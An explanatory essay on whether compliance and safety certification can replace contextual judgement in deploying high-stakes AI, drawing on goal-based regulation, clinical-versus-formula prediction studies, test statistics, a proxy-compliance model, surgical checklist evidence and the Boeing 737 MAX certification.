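# Can Regulatory Compliance and Safety Certification Replace Contextual Judgement in High-Stakes AI Deployment?

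## The question and the arguments on each side

Governments, standards bodies and companies set requirements for AI systems used where a mistake can deprive a person of life, liberty or livelihood. A medical-device law sets conditions for a tool that reads X-rays, or a city does so for software that ranks welfare claims, and someone checks the system against those conditions before staff use it. *Compliance* means meeting the requirements of a law, a standard or an internal policy. *Contextual judgement* means a decision by people who know the particular setting and take account of facts that no rule listed in advance. For example, a ward nurse may know that half her patients arrive by transfer and that their records arrive a day later, which the people who wrote the standard for the ward's prediction tool could not have known.

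The dispute is over how far compliance can substitute for contextual judgement, and whether it sometimes displaces that judgement. Much of the evidence comes from surgery and aviation rather than AI, because researchers have had far longer to study the checklists and certificates used there.

Four easily confused terms have different meanings. *Certification* is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. *Conformity assessment* is the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. Either the maker or an outside body may carry it out, so a product can pass without outside examination. The London School of Economics (LSE) describes an *audit*, in its traditional role, as a neutral process of "gathering, evaluating and presenting evidence" about an organisation. A *checklist* is a fixed list of items that someone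 confirms one by one.

A *safety case* is more demanding. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases* (2004), define it as a sound and persuasive argument, backed by written evidence, that a system is safe enough "for a given application in a given environment". They hold that a software component cannot be called safe or unsafe in isolation, because safety depends on where the component operates. A maker can show only that the component itself meets its published specification for accuracy, timing and failure behaviour. A certificate for an AI model has the same limit. It can cover the model's measured properties, but whether the model is safe also depends on the hospital or street where it is used.

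### Prescriptive and goal-based rules

*The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001), a paper by two staff of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority and two safety consultants, uses the example of a public path along the top of a cliff. A *prescriptive rule* requires the landowner to put up a rail one metre high at the edge. A *goal-based rule* requires the landowner to prevent people from falling over the edge, and leaves the means open. An inspector can check the rail with a tape measure. To check whether the landowner has met the goal-based rule, the inspector has to judge an argument about who walks there, how firm the ground is and why a hedge or a closed gate is enough.

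Penny and colleagues draw on two British inquiries, the Robens report of 1972 on workplace safety and the Cullen inquiry of 1990 into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, to identify three faults in prescriptive rules. First, the rules can shift blame away from the person responsible for safety. If a landowner builds a required safety rail and somebody still falls, people blame the rule and the regulator who wrote it, even though the legal duty of safety was always the landowner's. Second, prescriptive rules are based on past experience, so they can be useless or even dangerous in an industry that keeps inventing things. Third, they set out the best practice of the time they were written, and may later prevent firms from adopting something better.

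Those last two faults depend on how fast a field changes. Bishop and colleagues think that relying on accepted standards works well in stable fields, where long experience supports the standards, and badly where technology changes quickly. AI is plainly changing quickly, so the case for goal-based rules should be stronger there than in a stable field such as boiler-making.

But goal-based rules need people who can make a safety argument and people who can judge one. British defence standards had used the approach for several years by 2001, and Penny and colleagues report that some contractors struggled to produce reasonable arguments or convincing evidence. Safety expertise was scarce. Firms called in their safety staff after the design was finished and expected them to justify it. Often nobody had collected the data the argument needed, such as how many hours a component had run without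 a fault.

The same paper describes how the Civil Aviation Authority drafted a goal-based regulation for air traffic software, with five levels of rigour for the evidence suppliers must produce. The drafters knew that the right level depended partly on circumstances, and that a project under stress, with a complex requirement, a long chain of subcontractors and little experience, should face closer scrutiny than a small repeat job by a seasoned firm. The drafters prototyped scoring methods and decision graphs for choosing the level, but could not find a procedure fit to publish. Instead, the supplier proposed a level and the regulator accepted or rejected it. These experienced regulators could not turn their own contextual judgement into a rule, even in one narrow field.

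Goal-based regulation still uses compliance. Penny and colleagues treat conformity with a standard as useful evidence inside the larger argument, mostly about how carefully people built the system. The argument also needs evidence about how the system behaves.

### The case for rules

Human judges are inconsistent, and often reach different conclusions when they see the same file twice. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) describes a 1970 study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg that demonstrates this. Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to classify 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic from their personality-test profiles. Other people had diagnosed the patients independently. He then fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's answers, so that the model weighted the test scores as that clinician did. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate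 than the clinicians they imitated. Since each model contained no information that its clinician lacked, the only plausible explanation is that it applied the clinician's policy the same way every time.

Rules also give outsiders something to check. A person harmed by a system can ask a court to decide whether the operator met a written requirement, whereas a claim to have used good judgement is much harder to test. A requirement set well before launch by someone with no stake in the product also stays the same as the launch date approaches and money runs short. Even Michael Power, an accounting scholar at LSE and the best-known critic of excessive auditing, accepted in The Independent in 1994 that audits, often very demanding ones, are needed because both business and the public sector tend strongly towards fraud and waste without strict external oversight.

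The most important evidence for rules, though, is about accuracy. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a review of about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the formula did as well as the experts or better in every study. The earliest comparison they know of dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess took the records of 3,000 parolees in Illinois and counted how many of 21 factors were favourable for each man. He used no weights and no statistics beyond the count. Three prison psychiatrists who made their own forecasts were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but markedly worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable share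 of cases undecided.

Later work with a larger sample reached the same conclusion. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. By Kahneman and Klein's count, the formula did better in 63 studies, the two methods were about equal in 65, and the experts did better in 8. Grove and Meehl point out that in most of the studies the experts had an advantage, because they had all the information used in the formula and more. The experts' training and experience made little difference. The eight studies in which experts did better had nothing obvious in common, such as a profession or type of prediction.

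This is strong evidence, and people who defend professional judgement tend to underrate it. However, the studies only cover predictions about many similar individuals, where someone later recorded the outcome. An AI system that forecasts which patients will deteriorate is itself a formula for making such predictions, so the research is a reason to take its forecasts seriously, perhaps over the doctor's. But none of the 136 studies tested whether a committee should decide to approve the system for a particular hospital by running down a list of requirements.

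### The case for judgement

The oldest argument on the other side is that nobody can list every situation in advance. Aristotle observes in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws are written in general terms and some cases do not fit any general statement, so a just person corrects the law as the lawgiver would have done if present. He calls this correction equity. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the modern version in *The Concept of Law* (1961), under the name "open texture". A rule against vehicles in the park plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. More careful drafting only moves the doubtful cases, because drafters use general words and do not know the future. Similarly, a requirement to test a medical tool on the patients it will serve may not settle whether the tool needs retesting when the hospital opens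 a new clinic.

Meehl supplied the best-known counter-example to his own position. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but we then learn that he has broken his thigh bone and is immobile in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stick with 84%. No researcher would have put broken legs into the formula, because they are too rare. Grove and Meehl admit that the rarity of such facts doesn't make them unimportant, since there may be many different ones that together affect a sizable group of people.

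Grove and Meehl argue that experts mostly should not override the formula when they see a broken leg. Where expert and formula agree, they score the same, so any difference in their overall accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If experts were right more often than not in those cases, they would beat the formula overall, but the studies show that they do not. So the experts' overrides, taken together, do not improve accuracy. Experts remember when an override rescued a patient but forget the ones that did harm.

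The arithmetic is sound, but Grove and Meehl acknowledge that it covers less than it first seems to. Many disagreements with the formula occur because the expert has weighted the same facts badly, or differently from last week, rather than because the expert has noticed something special and overridden it. Those errors could outweigh a smaller number of good overrides. If so, forbidding overrides would make experts *worse*, since the careless errors would remain. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement. They advised setting a high threshold for overriding. A broken leg meets it because anyone can see the cast and everyone agrees that it rules out a trip to the cinema. A parole board's feeling that a prisoner has changed fails on both counts.

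Kahneman and Klein approach the same problem by asking when expert intuition can be trusted. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying the errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied the skill of firefighters and nurses. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly didn't. In their view, expert intuition deserves trust when the environment contains reliable cues to what will happen next and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, for example, could spot infants with dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. When researchers went through particular incidents with them, they identified cues that had not yet reached the medical literature. Stock-pickers and long-range political forecasters have no such cues, and their experience mainly makes them confident.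 In either case, an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is right. Skill can also vary within a single job, so an auditor may be good with accounts receivable but bad at detecting fraud.

Kahneman and Klein also set conditions for using a formula. There must be confidence that it uses the right variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, benefits that justify the cost, and a low likelihood that changing circumstances will make the formula obsolete. They add that people must keep supervising it, which is hard because operators grow passive when an algorithm makes the decisions.

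The decision to deploy an AI system meets few of the conditions on either list. A hospital board makes such decisions rarely and learns the results late or never, so it cannot have acquired the kind of skill the neonatal nurses had, and its hunches deserve little trust. But there are also too few similar past deployments to build a formula from, and conditions change constantly. People on site do know relevant facts, such as that the records arrive late, the scanner is an old model, or nobody staffs the alarm desk at night. These are broken-leg facts of the good sort, because anyone can verify them. The best case for contextual judgement in deployment rests on this kind of knowledge, and the case based on seasoned instinct is much weaker.

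Another worry is that requirements become less useful once they are applied. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the familiar wording that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. Test scores track safety as long as nobody has a reason to raise the scores for their own sake. Once a licence depends on the scores, a firm will look for the cheapest way to raise them, which may not improve safety.

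Power's complaint about auditing is related to Goodhart's problem but distinct from it. His pamphlet *The Audit Explosion* (1994) described how audit had spread from company accounts across British public life. He objected, in The Independent, that a narrow idea of audit had displaced public, local and face-to-face kinds of accountability. He wanted a better balance and did not want to abolish audits. The problem he described arises when an organisation gives up other ways of checking, whereas Goodhart's can arise even when everyone involved would gladly look beyond the measure.

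### What a clean test record can support

Certification relies heavily on testing, and a perfect test result supports an upper limit on a system's failure rate. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. At any higher failure rate, the chance of passing every test would be less than 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By this rule, 3,000 tests without a failure support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

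That statement holds for cases like the ones in the test. The *operating conditions* of a system are the places, users, inputs and circumstances for which people designed and tested it, and real use tends to stray outside them. Let a tenth of real cases be of a kind that the tests left out, and let the system fail on 5% of those. The overall failure rate can then reach

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.09% + 0.50% = 0.59%.

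This is nearly six times the supported figure, even though the test report contains no error. A hospital with 10,000 cases a year could have up to 59 failures when its staff expected at most 10, and 50 of the 59 would be among the same 1,000 patients.

More testing of the same sort barely helps. With 30,000 clean tests instead of 3,000, the first term shrinks to 0.009%, but the total only drops to about 0.51%. Better sampling would help much more. If the testers had drawn their 3,000 cases at random from the hospital's own patients, about 300 would have been of the missing kind and about 15 of those would have failed. The chance of a clean run would have been less than one in a million. This is the argument for *local validation*, which means testing a system on the cases and in the workflow of the place that will use it. But someone must first suspect that the local cases differ, and that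 usually has to be a person who works there.

The rule of three also shows why testing cannot support the strongest reliability claims, even with perfect sampling. Penny and colleagues put the highest mean time between failures that testing can convincingly support at about 100,000 hours. By the rule, supporting that figure takes 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years on a single machine. In their draft regulation, they therefore expected a second argument for the most critical functions, with evidence independent of the first.

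### Proxy compliance

The arithmetic so far assumes that everyone is honest and trying hard. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, ask what happens when a firm simply responds to its incentives. Their model has two organisations, a *provider* that makes an AI system available and a *deployer* that uses it. The provider chooses how open the system is to inspection and how much real work to put into preventing harm. The deployer adopts the system only if its openness meets a fixed minimum, such as a certification or procurement requirement, and then decides how closely to monitor it. A regulator can punish harm only where there is evidence of it, which comes from openness and monitoring.

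In the model, the chance of harm is θ − *e*, where θ is the initial risk and *e* is the provider's preventive work. The chance that usable evidence appears is 1 − exp(−α*t* − β*m*), which rises with openness *t* and monitoring *m*. The provider's expected penalty is the fine times the chance of harm times the chance of evidence, plus a term Δ for independent audits that the provider does not control.

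The provider therefore meets the floor exactly, because further openness costs money and makes a penalty more likely. It also does only as much preventive work as the expected penalty makes worthwhile. If the deployer has built its operations around the system and cannot easily switch, evidence of harm is of little use to it, so it monitors less. Less evidence then appears, the expected penalty falls, and the provider does less preventive work. Burnat and Davidson call the outcome *proxy compliance*: the provider satisfies the visible requirement but does less preventive work than would be best for society.

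Burnat and Davidson's worked example starts with a 60% risk of harm, and removing it entirely would be best for society. With high switching costs and no independent audit, the provider meets the floor, but the risk is still 37%. Lower switching costs reduce it to 27%, and adding a strong independent audit reduces it to zero. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that these numbers are illustrative, and the model has a single provider with no competition and no reputation to lose over time. The model shows that the mechanism is coherent, but how common proxy compliance is among real AI firms is an empirical question. Burnat and Davidson also warn that independent audits can become a formality.

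In this model, even a provider that complies cynically is safer than one that faces no requirement. For the high-switching-cost case, solving the same equations with no floor gives a chance of harm of about 51%, instead of 37%.

### Necessary, sufficient, or harmful

People who argue about compliance often conflate three claims: that it is necessary for safe deployment, that it is sufficient, and that it displaces judgement. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a person can consistently accept one and reject the others.

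The claim that compliance is necessary is false if taken literally, but it is much easier to defend as a policy. A landowner who closes the cliff path does not need a rail, and an outdated rule can forbid the safer design. But the alternative policy is to let deployers skip a requirement whenever they feel sure that it does not apply to them, and on Kahneman and Klein's evidence, that feeling is a poor guide to whether they are right. A sensible regime would allow exceptions and make the deployer argue for them in writing.

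A single counter-example refutes the claim that compliance is sufficient for safety. The standard one is the Boeing 737 MAX, an unsafe airliner that regulators had certified. The failure rate of 0.59% shows how this can happen without dishonesty. Few people would defend the claim if asked directly, but organisations act on it when they stop checking for safety problems once they have a certificate.

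The claim that compliance crowds out judgement is causal, and it is the hardest to establish. Penny and colleagues fear that responsibility may drift to the regulator, and Power fears that formal audit may displace local scrutiny. Staff may also stop checking a machine if they believe someone else has already checked it. Experiments on *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, make this plausible. But an accident at a certified organisation does not show that certification made anybody less careful. Showing that requires comparing how people behaved with and without the requirement. Even a fall in vigilance is ambiguous. In Burnat and Davidson's example, the deployer hardly monitors when switching costs are high, and does not monitor at all under the combined reform, because no harm remains to find.

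The last two claims call for different responses from a regulator. If compliance is merely insufficient, the regulator should keep the existing requirements and add what they lack, such as local validation. If compliance crowds out judgement, each added requirement risks making the problem worse, and the regulator may do better to reduce the requirements and put the effort into people who know the setting.

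## Surgical checklists: why the same list gave different results

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) launched a one-page checklist for operating rooms. A decade later, hospitals in 70% of the world's countries reported using it, according to *Checking In On The Checklist*, a report by Lifebox, which promotes the list. Some hospitals prepared for months before introducing it, while others introduced it because a ministry told them to. Researchers counted deaths before and after the checklist was introduced in both situations, so it is a good test of how much a requirement achieves by itself.

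### What the list requires

Staff go through 19 items aloud at three pauses. At *sign-in*, before the anaesthetic, the patient confirms their name, the operation and their consent. Staff check that the site is marked and that the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working. They also check whether the patient has allergies, a difficult airway or a risk of heavy bleeding. At *time-out*, just before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role. The team confirms the patient, the site and the procedure, checks that the patient has had antibiotics within the last hour, and displays the scans. The surgeon then describes any critical or unexpected steps, and the anaesthetist and nurses raise any concerns. At *sign-out*, before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms the sponge and needle counts and the specimen labels, and the team discusses any faulty equipment and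 the patient's recovery.

Most of these items verify a fact, such as whether the patient has an allergy. About six require people to talk to each other: the introductions, the three reviews before the cut, and the discussions of equipment and recovery. Someone can check a tick for the sponge count by counting again, but a tick for the surgeon's review shows only that somebody ticked it. The review's benefit comes from what the surgeon tells the team about the particular patient, which no list could specify in advance. The items that require talking are therefore useless without contextual judgement.

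### Eight hospitals and a province

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the list in eight hospitals in eight countries, from Seattle and London to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11% to 7%. The improvement remained statistically significant whichever hospital they left out of the analysis.

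Besides the checklist, each of these hospitals had a local investigator in charge, support from management and a full-time data collector. Haynes and colleagues measured each hospital's existing practice and told the local investigator where it was deficient before asking the hospital to introduce the checklist. The hospitals translated the list where necessary and adapted it to their own routines. They also had plenty of room to improve. Before the study, none of the eight held formal team briefings, and two did not routinely use a pulse oximeter during surgery. The researchers tracked six basic precautions, including timely antibiotics and a sponge count. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%.

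A before-and-after comparison can show that outcomes changed, but it can't separate the effect of the list from the effects of everything else that changed in the same months, including the presence of researchers. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024) summarises a later study of about 20,000 patients at Auckland City Hospital, one of the eight hospitals. The 90-day death rate was 4% before the list and 3% after it, a difference that chance could explain. Outcomes at the hospital improved from 2004 to 2013, both before and after it introduced the list.

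After the 2009 results, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, starting in July 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of surgery before adoption with three months after it at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 procedures. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. Complications fell significantly at six hospitals, any of which could have published its own figures as a success, and rose significantly at three. With 101 hospitals, chance alone would produce about five significant changes.

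The Ontario study has no control group either. Its great advantage is that it covers almost every surgical hospital in the province, including those with no enthusiasm for the list. Its data on complications come from administrative records, which are less reliable than reports from trained observers, though deaths are rarely recorded incorrectly.

### The dispute over Ontario

The surgeon Atul Gawande, whose research team helped the WHO to develop the list, replied in *When checklists work and when they don't* that the Ontario study was too small. Many of its patients had operations that almost never kill, such as eye surgery, so it could have missed a real fall in deaths. He is right that it could have missed a small fall, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. The observed difference, if real, meant about 60 fewer deaths in three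 months. The 18% reduction that Gawande reports from a programme in American veterans' hospitals, which included a day of team training, also falls just within the interval.

But the interval excludes anything like the halving of deaths in the eight hospitals. Even among inpatients alone, deaths fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, so the eye operations do not explain the gap. A better explanation is that Ontario had less to gain. PSNet, an American patient-safety site, points out that Ontario's rates before the list were already comparable to the rates earlier studies had found after it. In the richer half of the hospitals Haynes and colleagues studied, the fall in deaths from 0.9% to 0.6% was not statistically significant.

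Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, rejected the compliance figures in an editorial published with the study. After June 2010, Ontario's hospitals always reported using the list in at least 98% of operations. In a passage quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*, Leape wrote that "gaming is universal" and that whoever is responsible for the paperwork will make sure every box is ticked. He thought the checklist had probably failed because surgical teams had not actually used it. He also thought three months was too short for any effect to appear, according to The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*.

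The objection about time is weak. Urbach and colleagues counted outcomes from three to six months after each hospital adopted the list, and longer and shorter periods gave similar results. Haynes and colleagues resumed their count in the first week of use and still found a large effect. Gawande answers that a few hospitals with eager leaders can change in weeks, while a whole health system needs longer. That is plausible, but it attributes much of the effect to the leaders.

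Leape's point about compliance is much better, but anyone can defend a checklist against a bad result by supposing that nobody used it, so the claim needs evidence from inside operating rooms.

### Ticks and talk

*Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) reports on 294 operations observed at five British hospitals. The list was mandatory, and hospital audits showed high compliance. Teams attempted the time-out in 87% of operations but the sign-out in only 9%. They communicated all the required information in just over half of the time-outs. One hospital attempted the time-out in 42% of operations, while another attempted it in all of them.

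Video recordings allow a closer comparison. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, filmed 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital and compared what staff said with what a nurse had ticked in the patient's record. The records showed 89% of items as complete, against 47% on the video. These are some of the time-out items:

| Time-out item | Spoken at the right time | Ticked in the record |
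|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity | 100% | 100% |
| Procedure | 100% | 100% |
| Surgical site | 76% | 100% |
| Surgeon's review of critical events | 69% | 91% |
| Anaesthetist's review of critical events | 22% | 89% |
| Team introductions | 7% | 96% |

Everyone confirmed the patient's identity and the operation. The team introduced itself in three operations, but the records listed introductions in 43.

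The 47% figure understates how many of the physical checks staff did, because Møller and colleagues counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right moment. Staff checked the oximeter and the anaesthetic machine without announcing it, and they counted sponges aloud in every operation, though often too early to qualify. However, some of the conversations on the checklist hardly took place.

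*Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the same gap in 212 blood-vessel procedures at a Belgian centre. Staff reported completing 95.5% of the time-out items, but reviewers saw 46.8% completed on video. More experienced surgeons were less likely to start the time-out. *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026), a commentary on this work, points out that routine audits have a basic flaw, because the person who reports compliance belongs to the team and may be under pressure to report it well.

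The pause can still be useful. In *Prospective Investigation of the Operating Room Time-Out Process*, observers at one hospital saw teams stop ten time-outs because of safety concerns, even though most time-outs took less than a minute.

These observations make Leape's explanation of the Ontario results likely, but they cannot prove it because none of them come from Ontario. Ontario published each hospital's completion rate, which rewarded hospitals for ticking the boxes whether or not staff talked to each other. Under Goodhart's law, we would expect the completion rate to become a less reliable measure of how well staff used the checklist once hospitals treated it as a target.

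### Does proper use save lives?

The evidence that the list works when teams really use it is weaker than it looks. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where teams completed the whole list in only 39% of operations. Compared with patients treated before the hospital introduced the list, patients whose teams completed it had about a quarter of the odds of dying. Those with a partly completed list did no better than the earlier patients, and those with no list did worse.

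The link between fuller use of the checklist and lower mortality may not be a dose effect, because teams are more likely to skip the checklist when a patient is in immediate danger. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* found that staff at a neurosurgical centre in Nepal had not filled in the form for 38% of emergency operations. Emergency patients die more often anyway, so completed forms would be associated with survival even if the forms did nothing. The same doubt applies to *Impact of team performance on the surgical safety checklist on patient outcomes* (Al Abbas, Meier and colleagues, 2024), which studied 4,581 patients at one Texas centre and found lower mortality where teams performed the checklist better.

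Random assignment should remove this problem, and *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, describes two trials that used it. Researchers in Norway introduced the list to five surgical specialties in random order, so that specialties still waiting served as the comparison. Across 4,475 operations, complications fell, but deaths did not fall significantly. However, the researchers excluded the 26% of checklist operations in which teams had not complied, which reintroduces much of the bias that randomisation was meant to remove. In India, researchers randomised 700 patients to surgery with or without the list. Deaths fell, but the overall complication rate did not. The surgical teams knew which patients were in which group, and may have carried habits from one to the other.

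In 2019 the BMJ published a debate, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* Urbach and the surgeon Justin Dimick argued yes, and Haynes and Gawande argued no. Haynes and Gawande relied heavily on evidence from Scotland, where a national programme introduced the list with champions at every hospital and years of monitoring. A 2019 study by Ramsay and colleagues found that deaths among surgical inpatients there fell by 39%. Deaths did not fall similarly among patients who had no operation, so a general improvement in Scottish hospitals is an unlikely explanation. But the study cannot separate the list's effect from that of the wider safety programme it belonged to.

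The two sides also disagree about what the results from South Carolina show. Hospitals there could volunteer for a programme of coaching and team training built around the list. Those that completed it had a 22% reduction in deaths after inpatient surgery, and the others did not. Urbach and Dimick reply that there was no overall effect across the state, and that hospitals able to finish such a programme differ from the rest in ways that affect survival. Haynes and Gawande accept that teams with the capacity to improve are the most likely to adopt the list well, but argue that even motivated teams need tools.

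I'd expect readers of the debate's title to be surprised by how much the two sides share.

Urbach and Dimick want hospitals to keep using checklists, because the lists improve teamwork and involve nurses more, but they dispute the claim that a checklist halves deaths. Haynes and Gawande agree that England's early mandate, which came without support, produced a lot of documentation but only patchy improvement in practice.

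Researchers still disagree about whether the checklist adds anything to the training and leadership that accompany it. Few studies have tried to separate their effects. Qaiser and colleagues describe an American study in which 23.6% of past patients had suffered adverse events, compared with 15.9% of patients whose teams had received only training and 8.2% of those whose teams also used a checklist. This suggests that both training and the checklist matter, but the checklist group had only 73 patients, and the study did not assign patients at random.

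Reviews that combine the studies are favourable. Qaiser and colleagues report that deaths fell in 12 of 13 studies, but this counts any fall, whether or not it was significant. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, assessed three meta-analyses, each of which found that deaths fell by roughly a quarter. He rated confidence in all three as critically low because of flaws in how they combined results and dealt with unpublished studies. Most of the underlying research was observational. These pooled figures therefore cannot settle whether the list reduces deaths. The evidence seems to fit best with a modest benefit where hospitals support the list, and little or none where they merely report using it.

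### Michigan and the attempt to repeat it

There is a similar argument about an earlier checklist, used for inserting catheters into large veins in intensive care. Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported in 2006 on a programme in 108 Michigan units. According to The Incidental Economist, the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days within 18 months. The now-famous checklist was one part of the programme. Units also taught staff about infection control, put the supplies on one cart and discussed every day whether each catheter could come out. Staff stopped colleagues who broke the procedure, except in emergencies, and teams received their infection figures every month.

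England then tried to repeat the programme under the name Matching Michigan. In their 2013 evaluation, Julian Bion and colleagues found that infections fell there too, but that the decline did not speed up after units received the training. They thought the decline was probably part of a wider improvement already under way in English hospitals. Michigan had no control group, so a background trend may have contributed there as well.

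In 2011, the sociologist Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues, including Pronovost, sought to explain Michigan's success. They argued that units joined partly because their peers were joining, and that the programme linked them in a close network. In their account, staff came to see infections as a problem they could solve, when they had once seen them as an unavoidable part of intensive care, and the infection figures put pressure on units that lagged. The explanation is persuasive, but it was built after the event from a single success, so it is better treated as a hypothesis than as a finding.

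### When a checklist helps and when it becomes a form

Completion records overstate how much of the checklist surgical teams carry out. This is the best-supported finding, and researchers in Britain, Denmark and Belgium have usually found a wide gap. A regulator who relies on teams' own records learns little about their work.

There is also good evidence that a pause has to fit the work around it. Teams usually complete the time-out, when everyone is present and waiting to begin. *Best Practices for Surgical Safety in Orthopaedics* (Mohamed, Fuad and colleagues, 2025) describes how, at sign-out, the surgeon is rushing to finish the notes while the nurses pack instruments and the anaesthetist wakes the patient. *Remote Assessment of Real-World Surgical Safety Checklist Performance* (Riley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2024) found a time-out in 98% of 7,243 operations at North American centres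 and a closing debrief in 62%.

The evidence on leadership and teamwork is moderate. *Relationship Between Operating Room Teamwork, Contextual Factors, and Safety Checklist Performance* (Singer, Molina and Li, 2016) found that teams used the checklist as intended in only 3% of cases, and completed more of it when surgeons supported it and the team communicated well. Riley and colleagues found that teams who introduced themselves completed 31% of the time-out prompts, compared with 19% for other teams. These are correlations, and good teams may do everything better, including checklists.

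The evidence for adapting checklists locally is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. WHO's implementation manual (2009) recommends it, and Leape took the widespread use of unmodified lists in Ontario as a sign that hospitals had not done the necessary team-building. Yet Urbach and colleagues found that results did not vary much with the type of list. Only nine hospitals had customised theirs, so this is weak evidence against adaptation, but the evidence in favour is not much stronger.

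Feedback about outcomes was also part of the Michigan programme, but nobody has run the programme without it to see what difference it makes. Raising compliance alone may achieve little. In an orthopaedic audit that Mohamed and colleagues describe, education increased use of the list from 8% to 97%, but deaths and complications barely changed. However, the audit covered only 965 patients, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

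Making a checklist mandatory does not seem to reduce it to paperwork, since Scotland's was mandatory too. There is also no good evidence that checklists make teams less careful. González Mariño warns that ticking boxes by routine might create an illusion of safety, but he found no reports of harm from safety checklists. He adds that studies with negative results may have gone unpublished.

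## The Boeing 737 MAX: an aircraft certified as compliant

Certifying an airliner takes far longer than completing a surgical checklist. Boeing applied to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, for approval of the 737 MAX in June 2012 and received it in March 2017. By March 2019, two nearly new MAX aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. It is only partly right to describe the MAX, as people usually do, as a product that met the rules and was still unsafe.

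The fullest technical account is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's (JATR) *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA commissioned the review from specialists at its own offices, NASA and nine foreign regulators. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is much harsher. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it without the Republicans, but drew heavily on Boeing's own records.

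### MCAS and its single sensor

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing placed them differently, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. In tight turns at high speed, it risked failing the FAA's handling requirements, so Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the original version was mainly meant to make the aircraft's high-speed handling comply with the rules.

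MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the angle was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small movable wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to cover those conditions. The air pushes less hard on the tail at low speed, so the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. The original version of MCAS could move it about 0.6 degrees per activation, and the final version up to 2.5 degrees. Christopher Hart, who chaired the JATR, described a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

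The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS would push the nose down again.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised what the stabiliser was doing and told the crew to use two switches that cut its electrical power. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported the warnings he had seen but did not mention the switches.

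A different crew flew the aircraft the next day. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then ordered a procedure for unwanted stabiliser movement to be added to Boeing's manual. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings shortly after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing 157 people.

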